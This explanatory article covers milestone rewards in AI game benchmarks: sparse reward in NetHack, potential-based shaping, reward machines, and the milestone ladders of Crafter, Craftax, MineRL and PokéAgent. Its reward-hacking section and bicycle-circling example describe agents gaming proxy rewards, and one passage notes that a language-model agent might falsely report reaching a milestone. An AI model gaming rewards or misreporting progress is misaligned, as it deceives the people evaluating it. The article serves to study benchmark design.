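# Milestone rewards and achievement verification in game benchmarks for AI agents

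## What milestone rewards are and why game benchmarks use them

A milestone reward is a number that an AI agent receives for reaching a defined intermediate event in a game, such as crafting a tool or beating a gym leader (a boss in the Pokémon games). Designers of game benchmarks, which are standard tests that score AI agents in a game, choose a set of these events, use software to detect them, and usually reward each one only once per playthrough. They do this because many games reward the final goal so late and so rarely that a learning program never gets anything to learn from. Designers can also use the same events to score agents that do not learn from the rewards.

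### Learning from reward

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the basic setup in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (in a game, roughly the situation on the board or screen) and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and reaches a new state. For chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

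A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: it assigns a probability to each available action in each state, and learning consists of changing those probabilities. An episode is one play of the game, from a starting state to death, completion or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the agent's objective is the highest return on average. Often the sum gives less weight to rewards that come later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, writes the return from step t onwards as

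$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 all rewards count alike. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now, and the same reward 1,000 steps ahead is worth about 0.00004. Hare (2019), in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reasons for discounting: it makes the agent favour nearer rewards, and it allows for uncertainty about the future. It also means that a distant prize can all but vanish from the sum, which matters a good deal in long games.

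### Sparse reward: the case of NetHack

A reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step. If only winning is rewarded, NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, has among the sparsest rewards of any game. To win, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, get back out, cross five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascension. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) built the software that lets learning agents play the game. *The NetHack Learning Environment*, their paper, reports that successful games by experts usually last tens of thousands of turns.

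Ascension is easy to verify because the game program registers the win, but it rarely happens. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that only about 0.96% of the games on one public server in January 2024 ended in ascension, even though most players there knew what they were trying to do. An untrained agent that presses keys more or less at random has no realistic chance. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, that rewarding ascension alone provides no usable learning signal.

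Broadly, the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they preceded a better return than expected, and less likely if they preceded a worse one. If every episode returns 0, the algorithm receives the same number for a game that ended on the first floor as for one that ended on the thirtieth, so nothing pushes the policy towards the thirtieth floor. Hare describes the extreme case, in which an agent never receives a reward and never learns the task.

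Even if the agent did win once by a fluke, it would face the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many thousands of earlier actions contributed to the outcome. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads a research group at the Russian institute AIRI, gives an example in *«Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ»*, an interview with the newspaper Kommersant. Hunger is the second most common cause of death among his group's bots, with more than a thousand cases, and the mistake behind it (not securing food) happens several thousand turns before the death. Pokémon Red has a milder version of this problem. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent there may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge for defeating a gym leader.

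In 2020 Küttler and colleagues thought that solving NetHack was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. He believes it was the first ascension by a language-model agent. This result may not show that agents can learn from sparse reward, because Astra did not have to discover the game from a signal that stays at 0 until the very end. It already knew a great deal from its training on text, and it wrote its own harness, the software around a model that supplies observations, memory, tools and actions. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that grades language models on several games, lists sparse reward among the main reasons that agents starting from nothing struggle with NetHack.

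The win is also some way from what Küttler and colleagues mean by solving the game, which is ten ascensions in a row on dungeons the agent has not seen, with randomly chosen characters. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the wins by AI agents and hand-written bots so far as narrow affairs that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. (They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and were promoting their own search tool, which they say finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons.)

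### A ladder in miniature

Suppose a game designer wants an agent only to mine a block of stone. Mining stone requires a pickaxe, making a pickaxe requires a table, and building a table requires wood. Suppose also that an untrained agent stumbles on wood in one episode out of a hundred, that one in a hundred of those episodes also yields a table, and that the same odds apply to the pickaxe and then the stone. If the designer rewards only stone, the agent gets its first reward after roughly 100 million episodes. If the designer also rewards wood, the first reward comes after about a hundred episodes, and once the agent collects wood reliably, it makes its first table after about a hundred more. This is the case for intermediate rewards, though the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent learns each step properly before the next.

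Each of the four events is a milestone, also called an "achievement" in many benchmarks. A ladder is the full set of milestones, with their order or dependencies and their weights.

| Milestone | Must come first | Evidence in the game program | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | nothing | wood count goes up | 1, first time only |
| Build table | wood | a table appears on the map | 1, first time only |
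| Make pickaxe | table | pickaxe count goes up | 1, first time only |
| Mine stone | pickaxe | stone count goes up | 1, first time only |

The evidence in the table comes from the engine state, the variables that the game program keeps, such as inventory counts, map positions and flags for past events. A benchmark could instead use the agent's self-report, its own statement that it has reached a milestone. A language-model agent might write that it has a pickaxe when the inventory count for pickaxes is zero. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as external to the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A reward that depends on self-report breaks this rule, because the agent can produce the evidence by writing a sentence.

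Because of the words "first time only", each milestone gives a one-time reward. The benchmark enforces this with an unlock record, a stored list of the milestones already reached in the current episode. Suppose the agent collects wood at step 40, collects more at step 41, builds the table at step 90, makes the pickaxe at step 120 and mines stone at step 200. It receives 1 at each of these steps except step 41, when the record already contains wood. Its return without discounting is 4. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start is about 1.51, of which the stone accounts for only 0.13. The record is empty again when the next episode begins, so collecting wood is rewarded once more. If a designer instead rewarded every log, the reward would be dense, meaning it comes often, for small steps or for repeated events.

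Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, formally define this arrangement as an achievement-based environment, which has a finite set of achievements and rewards the agent only when it completes one of them for the first time in an episode. They point out that the same action in the same situation, such as chopping a tree, can therefore earn a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, whereas in the standard theory the current state determines the probability of each possible next reward. Including the record of unlocked achievements in the state fixes this. With four achievements there are 2⁴ = 16 possible records, so each situation in the game splits into as many as 16 states.

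Milestone rewards make steps with zero reward less common but don't eliminate them. Zhou and Garg still call the reward in such environments sparse, and add that it can confuse the learner because different achievements give the same reward. In their version of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, a standard learning agent reached 17 of the 21 achievements in more than 1% of episodes and almost never reached the other four. If two milestones are far apart, getting from one to the next is itself a small sparse-reward problem.

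### Reward and metric

So far the ladder has served as a reward that changes the agent's policy during training. People can also use it afterwards as a metric to grade the agent. They usually report the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a given milestone at least once.

A metric that counts only the final goal has a sparse-reward problem. If two agents each play a hundred games of NetHack and neither ascends, both score zero, even if one regularly gets ten levels deeper. A ladder of milestones distinguishes them, and it remains informative after the final goal has been reached. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents running on a Google model a single instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, without naming any intermediate steps. The team succeeded after 27 hours and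 14 minutes. The researchers charted the run as thirteen steps, from stone tools to the dragon. The chart shows that the agents entered the dragon's realm after 13 hours and 33 minutes and then needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

Many language-model agents are graded on milestones but not trained on them, at least not during the test. Other agents are trained on the same quantity used to grade them, as happened with NetHack's in-game score. This difference affects how to interpret any result, because a milestone that is only a measurement becomes something for the training process to maximise, by whatever route works, once it is also a training reward. Dharna and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

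### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward or score through behaviour the designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as its first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward function, which represents what the designer wants, from a proxy, which the agent optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

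Suppose the true reward in the stone game is 1 for mining stone and 0 for anything else, while the proxy gives 1 for every log and 1 each for the table, the pickaxe and the stone. An agent that only chops 60 logs gets 60 from the proxy and 0 from the true reward. An agent that gathers 5 logs, makes the table and the pickaxe, and mines the stone gets 8 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy is hackable because the first agent scores higher on it despite having the lower true reward.

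Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant (leaving aside the trivial case in which both rank all policies alike). An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, so any useful set of intermediate rewards is hackable in principle. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability only establishes that a bad pair of policies exists. Finding out whether training actually ends up at the bad one takes experiments.

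Sutton and Barto argue that a chess program should receive reward only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. This is good advice for chess, because a game lasts about seventy moves on average (Kurenkov's figure) and always ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so even two weak programs get a result every time they play each other. A beginner at NetHack gets no comparable feedback. Dharna and colleagues accept that proxies are often unavoidable when the true objective is too sparse to optimise directly. They say the difficulty is finding a proxy that still induces the intended behaviour when an agent optimises hard for it.

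### What the designer has to decide

A designer has to decide which events count as milestones. In the stone game, every milestone is a prerequisite for getting stone, so reaching one is progress towards that goal. Most games are messier, and a designer may be tempted to include events just because they are easy to detect or because good players happen to trigger them.

A benchmark can check whether an agent reached a milestone using the game engine's state, an image of the screen, or the agent's own report. A false success distorts both training, where the agent is rewarded for it, and evaluation, where it counts toward the reported results.

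Finally, the designer has to choose how many points each milestone is worth and how to combine them into a score. These choices can change which agent ranks higher. For example, one agent might collect wood in every episode but never get further, while another completes all four milestones in one episode out of four and none in the rest. With one point per milestone, both average 1 point per episode. If stone is worth two points, the second agent leads by 1.25 to 1. If the benchmark instead counts the episodes with at least one milestone, the first agent leads by 100% to 25%.

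## Theory: why a milestone is paid once, and what that does not guarantee

A small reward that an agent can collect again and again may be worth more to it than winning the game. Suppose an agent stands next to a tree that regrows every 10 steps, and each log earns +1. The final prize is worth 10 and lies 300 steps away. With γ = 0.99, an agent that takes a log now and stays at the tree for good has a return of

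$$1 + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^{10}} \approx 10.5$$

An agent that sets off for the prize instead gets 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.49. Leaving becomes the better choice only if the designer raises the prize above 213.

Removing the discount doesn't help. In an episode of 10,000 steps with γ = 1, the tree yields about 1,000 points. The agent shouldn't leave even near the end, because in the last 300 steps it would earn 30 points at the tree and only 10 on the way to the prize.

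Now suppose that only the first log in each episode earns a reward. Staying at the tree earns 1 in total, while taking the log and then walking to the prize earns about 1.49, so the reward for logs no longer gives the agent a reason to skip the prize.

### Riding in circles

The loop problem turned up early in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. (OpenAI describes a related failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).)

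Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If it can repeat this enough times, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

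One repair is to penalize the agent by 3 for each step to the left. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything, so the agent on the bicycle gains nothing by circling.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. In the bicycle example the potentials of the first four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the game's own reward plus

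$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (Episodes that can end in more than one way need an extra condition, which comes up below.) The proof is short. Let Q\*(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and everything after it:

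$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the game with the added reward, and its solution is the original Q\* minus Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that the same subtraction works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

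Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may produce a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows more has other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every transformation that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

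The theorem guarantees that the added rewards don't change the optimal policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the potential. The ideal potential for each state is the best return the agent can expect from it, because the added rewards then show at every step whether a move was good. Designers have to estimate these values because they aren't known before the agent has learned the game.

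One of the test problems of Ng and colleagues already looks like a milestone ladder. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then walk to a goal. Their simpler potential is

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has accomplished and t is an estimate of the steps it needs to reach the goal directly. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The agent therefore earns 4 for every flag, once, with no rule against paying twice.

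### The unlock record belongs in the state

A potential is a function of the state, so Ng and colleagues had to add the flags collected so far to the state before they could use the number of flags in the potential. For a milestone ladder, the state must likewise include the milestones reached so far.

The theorem assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. A one-time reward satisfies this assumption only if the state includes the unlock record. Zhou and Garg write the reward at step t as a product. The first factor is 1 if the step completes an achievement, and each earlier step contributes a factor that is 0 if that step completed the same achievement. The product therefore depends on the whole history of the episode, which the unlock record condenses to one yes or no per achievement.

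The 21 achievements in Zhou and Garg's version of Crafter would allow 2²¹ records, or about 2.1 million, if they were independent. Dependencies rule out many of these. In the stone game of the previous section, dependencies such as needing a table before a pickaxe leave only 5 of 16 records that can occur.

Suppose the agent has no memory and can't see the record of which milestones it has reached. If it chops wood ten times in an episode and only the first chop earns a reward of 1, its best estimate of the reward for each chop is the average, 0.1. That is too low before the first log and too high afterwards. The screen often reveals part of the record. For example, a pickaxe in the inventory shows that the agent has made one. But if the agent has spent all its wood on a table and wandered off, its inventory has no wood in it, much as at the start. A designer can fix this by including the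 record in what the agent observes, or by giving the agent a memory.

### Reward machines

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a general notation for rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states, U, that the software tracks alongside the game. It also has a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for the reward on each transition. A separate labelling function lists the events that have just happened in the game.

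For the stone game, the machine has five states and starts in u₀. When the labelling function lists "wood collected", the machine moves to u₁ and the agent receives a reward of 1. Collecting more wood leaves the machine in u₁ and earns 0. The table then moves the machine to u₂, the pickaxe to u₃ and the stone to u₄, each with a reward of 1. The reward is Markov with respect to pairs of a game state and a machine state, S × U, but not with respect to the game states S alone, so an agent should base its choices on both states. Zhou and Garg therefore treat one-time achievement rewards as a special case of reward machines.

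The notation can also express conditions that a simple checklist can't. In one example, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. If it steps on one, the machine moves to a state from which no reward is possible. Another task requires both coffee and mail, in either order, and its machine needs five states: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, both, and delivered. Tracking n milestones that an agent can reach in any order takes 2ⁿ machine states, one for each possible unlock record.

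A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without an upper bound. A machine with eleven states can reward the first ten logs, but no reward machine can give a reward of 1/n for the nth log however large n gets.

Toro Icarte and colleagues used the machine to define the task and also showed it to the learner. Their method keeps a separate set of value estimates for every machine state. It can update all of them after each action because the software can work out what reward the same action would have earned from any other machine state. In the stone game, the agent would still learn how to earn the first reward from u₀ when it makes a chop that earns nothing in u₁. They prove that, given unlimited experience, the method converges to an optimal policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. *Reward Machines* (Toro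 Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) added a method that derives shaping rewards from the machine automatically.

All of this depends on the labelling function being accurate. If it lists a pickaxe that the agent doesn't have, the machine still advances to its next state and gives the reward.

### A ladder is almost a potential

Once the unlock record is part of the state, a designer can write a one-time ladder as a potential. Let B be the set of milestones in the record and wᵢ the weight of milestone i. Define the potential as the total weight unlocked so far:

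$$\Phi(s,B) = \sum_{i \in B} w_i$$

With γ = 1, the added reward F is the change in this total. It equals wᵢ on the step that unlocks milestone i and 0 on every other step, so the agent receives each weight once. This seems to mean that a designer can add one-time milestone rewards to any game without changing the best policy.

It doesn't follow, because of what happens when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up F over an episode that starts in s₀ and stops after N steps in state s_N. All the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

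$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where U is the original return and U_Φ the return with shaping. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), so that term does no harm. But its actions do affect where the episode stops, and γᴺΦ(s_N) can therefore change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the designer assigns them potentials of 1,000 and 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the first for any γ above 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward F to zero on the final step, but that wasn't enough, because unequal potentials one step before the end cause the same problem.

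Setting Φ to 0 in whatever state the episode stops does fix the problem, as long as this includes episodes that stop at a time limit. In the stone game, an agent that dies with three milestones then gets +1 three times and −3 on its last step. An agent that mines the stone gets +1 four times and then −4. In both cases the ladder adds nothing to the total. It changes only the timing of rewards, which can help a learner.

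Milestone rewards in benchmarks normally have no such final charge. In some benchmarks, it would make no sense. For example, the goal of Crafter, as Zhou and Garg describe it, is to unlock as many achievements as possible. If the software took the points back at the end, every policy would have a return of zero and there would be nothing to learn. Crafter also has no separate final reward for the milestones to distort. The theorem matters when a designer wants the agent to win the game and uses milestones to help it get there. In that case, adding milestone rewards without the final charge changes the objective, and the proof by Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

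Discounting also makes an ordinary milestone ladder differ from potential-based shaping. When γ is below 1, F subtracts a small amount on every step, in proportion to the potential the agent already holds. With γ = 0.99 and three points unlocked, F is −0.03 on a step where nothing new is unlocked. An ordinary ladder subtracts nothing on that step, so the two differ well before the episode ends.

### What paying once does guarantee

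A one-time ladder still limits what the agent can earn from it in an episode to the sum of its weights, W. Suppose that winning the game earns P. Without discounting, the milestone returns of any two policies differ by at most W, so the ladder can reverse their ranking by win rate only if their win rates differ by no more than W/P.

If a game rewards four milestones with 1 each, once per episode, and a win with a prize of 100, a policy that wins 30% of its games has an average return of at least 30. A policy that wins 25% can average at most 25 + 4 = 29, so milestones can't put it ahead. With a prize of 10, the milestones together are worth 0.4 of the prize, and an agent might give up as much as 40 percentage points of its win rate to collect them. If the agent could collect a milestone reward repeatedly, only the length of the episode would limit the total.

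This argument weakens quickly with discounting. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 100 that is 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.004 at the start, far less than a nearby milestone.

### Distortions that remain

Discounting favours milestones that are close and easy. Suppose an agent has food for one trip. A cave 20 steps away has a milestone worth 1, and a mine 200 steps away has one worth 5. With γ = 0.99, the cave is worth 0.82 at the outset and the mine 0.67, so the agent should go to the cave. With γ = 0.999, the cave is worth 0.98 and the mine 4.09, so it should go to the mine. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.991. A designer who chose the weights to make the mine five times as important might not notice that a setting in the learning algorithm had reversed the preference. The problem also occurs outside games. The abstract of a robotics study on Toro Icarte's web page reports that, on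 tasks designed to need no special exploration, standard learning methods often neglected long-term effects because of discounting.

Flat weights, meaning the same reward for every milestone, discourage risk. Suppose an agent expects to collect 4 more points on the surface. It can also descend to a dungeon, where it receives a milestone reward of w on arrival but then has a 50% chance of dying before it can return for the 4 points. Staying is worth 4, and descending is worth w + 0.5 × 4. If this is the agent's only chance to descend, it should do so only if w is greater than 2. With flat weights w is 1, so it should stay. If the danger comes before the reward, the agent has to survive to receive anything, and w must be greater than 4.

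The agent may be able to postpone the descent. Without discounting or a time limit, it should then finish everything on the surface first and take the risk last, for a total of 4 + w. If the episode has a step limit or the character can starve, the episode may end before the agent descends. An agent that is bad at surface tasks and expects only 1 more point there should descend for any reward above 0.5. As it gets better at the easy milestones, it has more to lose by descending, so it has less reason to practise the hard ones. The obvious remedy is to give harder milestones larger weights, as Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter, does.

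Optional milestones can draw an agent away from the goal. Suppose an agent is certain to win a prize of 10 if it goes straight to it. It passes four side rooms on the way, each with a milestone worth 1 and a 5% chance of death before the agent collects it. With one room left, entering is worth 0.95 × (1 + 10) = 10.45, more than the 10 for skipping it. By the same calculation, the agent should enter all four, which raises its expected return to about 11.67 but lowers its win rate from 100% to about 81%. Anyone who watched only the training reward would think the agent had improved. Milestones that the agent had to pass on its way to the prize would not create this conflict.

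These agents maximise their return without exploiting a loophole in the unlock record or collecting any reward twice. The designer's weights and discount factor give the highest return to behaviour the designer did not want.

### Once per episode or once in training

A designer could keep one unlock record for all of training instead of clearing it at the start of each episode. The agent would then be rewarded for the first log it ever collects and for none after that. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would probably defeat the purpose of the ladder.

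An agent that is paid only for its first log can unlearn the value of chopping, because a learning algorithm usually changes its estimates a little at a time. In Q-learning, a basic method that Toro Icarte and colleagues build on, the agent moves its estimate for an action part of the way towards the result it has just observed. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way each time. The first log earns a reward of 1 and raises the estimate for chopping to 0.1. If the next 22 chops earn nothing and lead to nothing else of value, the estimate falls below 0.01.

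Milestone rewards in the stone game save time only if the agent learns to reach each milestone reliably before it reaches the next one by chance. An agent rewarded for collecting wood in every episode can practise until it succeeds nearly every time. If it is rewarded only once in all of training, it may never become reliable, in which case finding stone would still take about 100 million episodes.

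A lasting record also makes the reward depend on the history of training. Two identical episodes can have different returns because one came earlier. To restore the Markov property, the state would have to include everything the agent had ever unlocked, and the agent could never return to a state with fewer unlocks in order to practise.

Rewarding first discoveries makes more sense in a system that stores what it finds. Zhou and Garg describe Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of states it has reached and trains policies to return to them before exploring further. The archive preserves a discovery even if the agent gets no second reward for it. Other methods give a bonus for reaching a state, and the bonus shrinks as the agent visits that state more often.

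Resetting the record reopens a version of the loop problem, because an agent could collect the easy milestones, die quickly, and collect them again in the next episode. Learning algorithms normally prevent this by counting no reward after an episode ends. Grześ notes that they have to set the value of the final state to zero, since the agent takes no further actions there. If a programmer forgets this step and lets the value of the next episode carry over, the agent can learn to die early so that it can collect the first few milestones again.

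## How benchmarks choose, order and weight their milestones

Most game benchmarks reward each milestone once per episode, but they differ in which events count as milestones, how many points each is worth, and where the list ends.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game for testing learning agents. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and needs food, water and sleep to stay alive. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster, then expanded it from one map to nine floors, adding a final boss and dungeons inspired by NetHack.

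MineRL is a research toolkit that turns Minecraft into tasks for learning agents. In its ObtainDiamond task, the agent starts in a random world with no items and must obtain a diamond. MineRL's *General Information* lists the reward for each item along the way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on the general-purpose learning algorithm DreamerV3, keeps the same items but changes the points for its Minecraft experiments.

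*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the team ran in 2025 and then turned into a permanent benchmark. One of its two tracks, Speedrunning, measures how far and how fast an agent gets through the opening of Pokémon Emerald.

| Benchmark | Milestones | Dependencies | Weights | Payment | Discount factor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
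| Crafter | 22 | Tree; 10 lead to the diamond | 1 each; ±0.1 per health point | First time per episode | Left to the trainer | 1 million training steps |
| Craftax | 65 | Tree spread over nine floors | 1, 3, 5 or 8; ±0.1 per health point | First time per episode | Left to the trainer | 1 billion or 1 million training steps |
| MineRL ObtainDiamond | 12 | Almost a straight line | 1 rising to 1,024 | First time per episode | Left to the trainer | 8 million training steps (2021 competition) |
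| MineRL ObtainDiamondDense | Same 12 | Same | Same | Every time | Left to the trainer | For training, not final evaluation |
| DreamerV3's Minecraft task | Same 12 | Same | 1 each; ±0.01 per health point | First time per episode | Left to the trainer | 100 million training steps |
| PokéAgent Speedrunning | 15 | Order of the story | 1 each | Once | 1 | No cap on training; time counts |

### Trees and lines

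Crafter has 22 achievements, one more than the version that Zhou and Garg used. Hafner made some of them independent of each other, to test how widely an agent explores, and linked others in chains, to test how deeply it explores. The chain to the diamond has ten steps:

1. Collect wood.
2. Place a table made from the wood.
3. Make a wood pickaxe next to the table.
4. Mine stone with the wood pickaxe.
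5. Make a stone pickaxe from wood and stone.
6. Mine coal.
7. Build a furnace from stone.
8. Mine iron with the stone pickaxe.
9. Make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron, next to the table and the furnace.
10. Mine a diamond with the iron pickaxe.

The order isn't completely fixed, since an agent can mine coal before stone or build the furnace after finding iron. Hafner's written description of the chain leaves out the stone pickaxe, which the game requires for mining iron. Each step earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it, but the repeats that the chain requires, such as going back for more wood, earn nothing.

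The other 12 achievements are off this path. Three are making swords of wood, stone and iron. The others are placing a stone, drinking water, eating a cow, waking up after sleep, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, collecting a sapling, planting it, and eating the fruit. Some of these still help an agent reach the diamond, because it will die without water or food. Making the iron sword can hinder it by using up iron and coal that it also needs for the pickaxe. Eating the fruit is difficult because the plant may take many hundreds of steps to ripen, so the agent has to plant the sapling long before it can get the reward for eating the fruit.

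MineRL's ladder has no such side branches, since a player who starts with nothing normally needs all 12 items: log, planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, furnace, stone pickaxe, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond. The order can vary in only a few places, such as whether a player with planks makes sticks or the crafting table first.

With these dependencies, only 16 of the 4,096 combinations of MineRL's 12 items can occur, compared with roughly 18,000 of about 4.2 million combinations in Crafter. Two MineRL agents with eight milestones each must share at least seven, whereas two Crafter agents with eight achievements each may share none. For example, one may have collected iron while the other drank, ate, slept, fought and farmed without collecting wood. The number of milestones therefore describes a MineRL agent's progress almost completely, but gives much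 less information about what a Crafter agent can do.

PokéAgent's 15 milestones follow the game's story, from Littleroot Town, where the game begins, to defeating Roxanne, the first gym leader. Karten and colleagues point out that the route only looks linear. A program that always headed for the next town on the map would get stuck, because an agent has to return to earlier areas, choose between branching paths and complete some objectives before it can make progress elsewhere.

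Milestones that follow a story line suit a benchmark that measures how quickly an agent can finish, because every agent has to pass the same points and the designers can compare times at each one. They don't reward an agent for discovering something off the route. Crafter rewards such discoveries, but it has no single halfway point at which to time every agent, because agents can take so many different routes.

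The difference also affects the problem of optional milestones from the previous section, where an agent risked a prize to collect points in side rooms. Pursuing optional milestones isn't necessarily a fault in Crafter, since the agent's task is to unlock as many achievements as it can. In MineRL's ObtainDiamond task, rewards for optional milestones could give agents a reason to put off the diamond. MineRL's designers avoided this conflict by leaving out such rewards, though an agent may still prefer a safe milestone to a dangerous one.

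### Flat weights and dangerous places

Crafter gives the same reward for drinking water as for mining a diamond. It also subtracts 0.1 for each health point the agent loses and adds 0.1 for each one it regains. An agent can't gain reward by getting hurt and recovering, because the two amounts cancel. Without discounting, the health rewards over an episode add up to 0.1 times the agent's net change in health. This is the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues described, except that Crafter doesn't cancel the potential at the end of the episode.

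The player has at most nine health points, so this sum lies between −0.9 and 0. Hafner notes that rounding the return up to a whole number therefore gives the number of achievements. An agent that unlocks 12 achievements and then dies has a return of 11.1, which rounds up to 12.

Hafner warns that an agent with limited capacity may maximise a flat reward by mastering easy tasks and ignoring hard ones. He keeps the reward flat but evaluates agents with a separate score that gives more weight to rare achievements.

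Matthews and colleagues also gave every Craftax achievement the same reward at first. In their early experiments, monsters usually killed the agent soon after it went down into the dungeons, so it learned to stay out of them. The game already encouraged descent by giving the player an experience point for each new floor to spend on strength, dexterity or intelligence, but this doesn't help an agent that dies soon after arriving.

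Matthews and colleagues then sorted the 65 achievements into basic, intermediate, advanced and very advanced tiers, with rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 8 per achievement. The paper gives no figures for the early experiments, so it supports the claim that flat weights failed for their agents but doesn't show how much the new weights helped.

In the previous section's example, a risky descent was worthwhile only for a reward above 2, or above 4 if the agent had to survive the danger before collecting it. A reward of 3 exceeds the lower threshold and 5 exceeds both, but a flat reward of 1 exceeds neither. The penalty for damage makes the descent even less attractive. With nine health points, as in Crafter, a quick death subtracts 0.9, almost as much as a flat reward of 1 adds.

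MineRL's weights rise much more steeply than those of Craftax. They roughly double from one stage to the next, except for a fourfold jump at the end:

| Item | MineRL | DreamerV3's task |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 1 |
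| Iron ingot | 128 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1 |
| Total | 1,571 | 12 |

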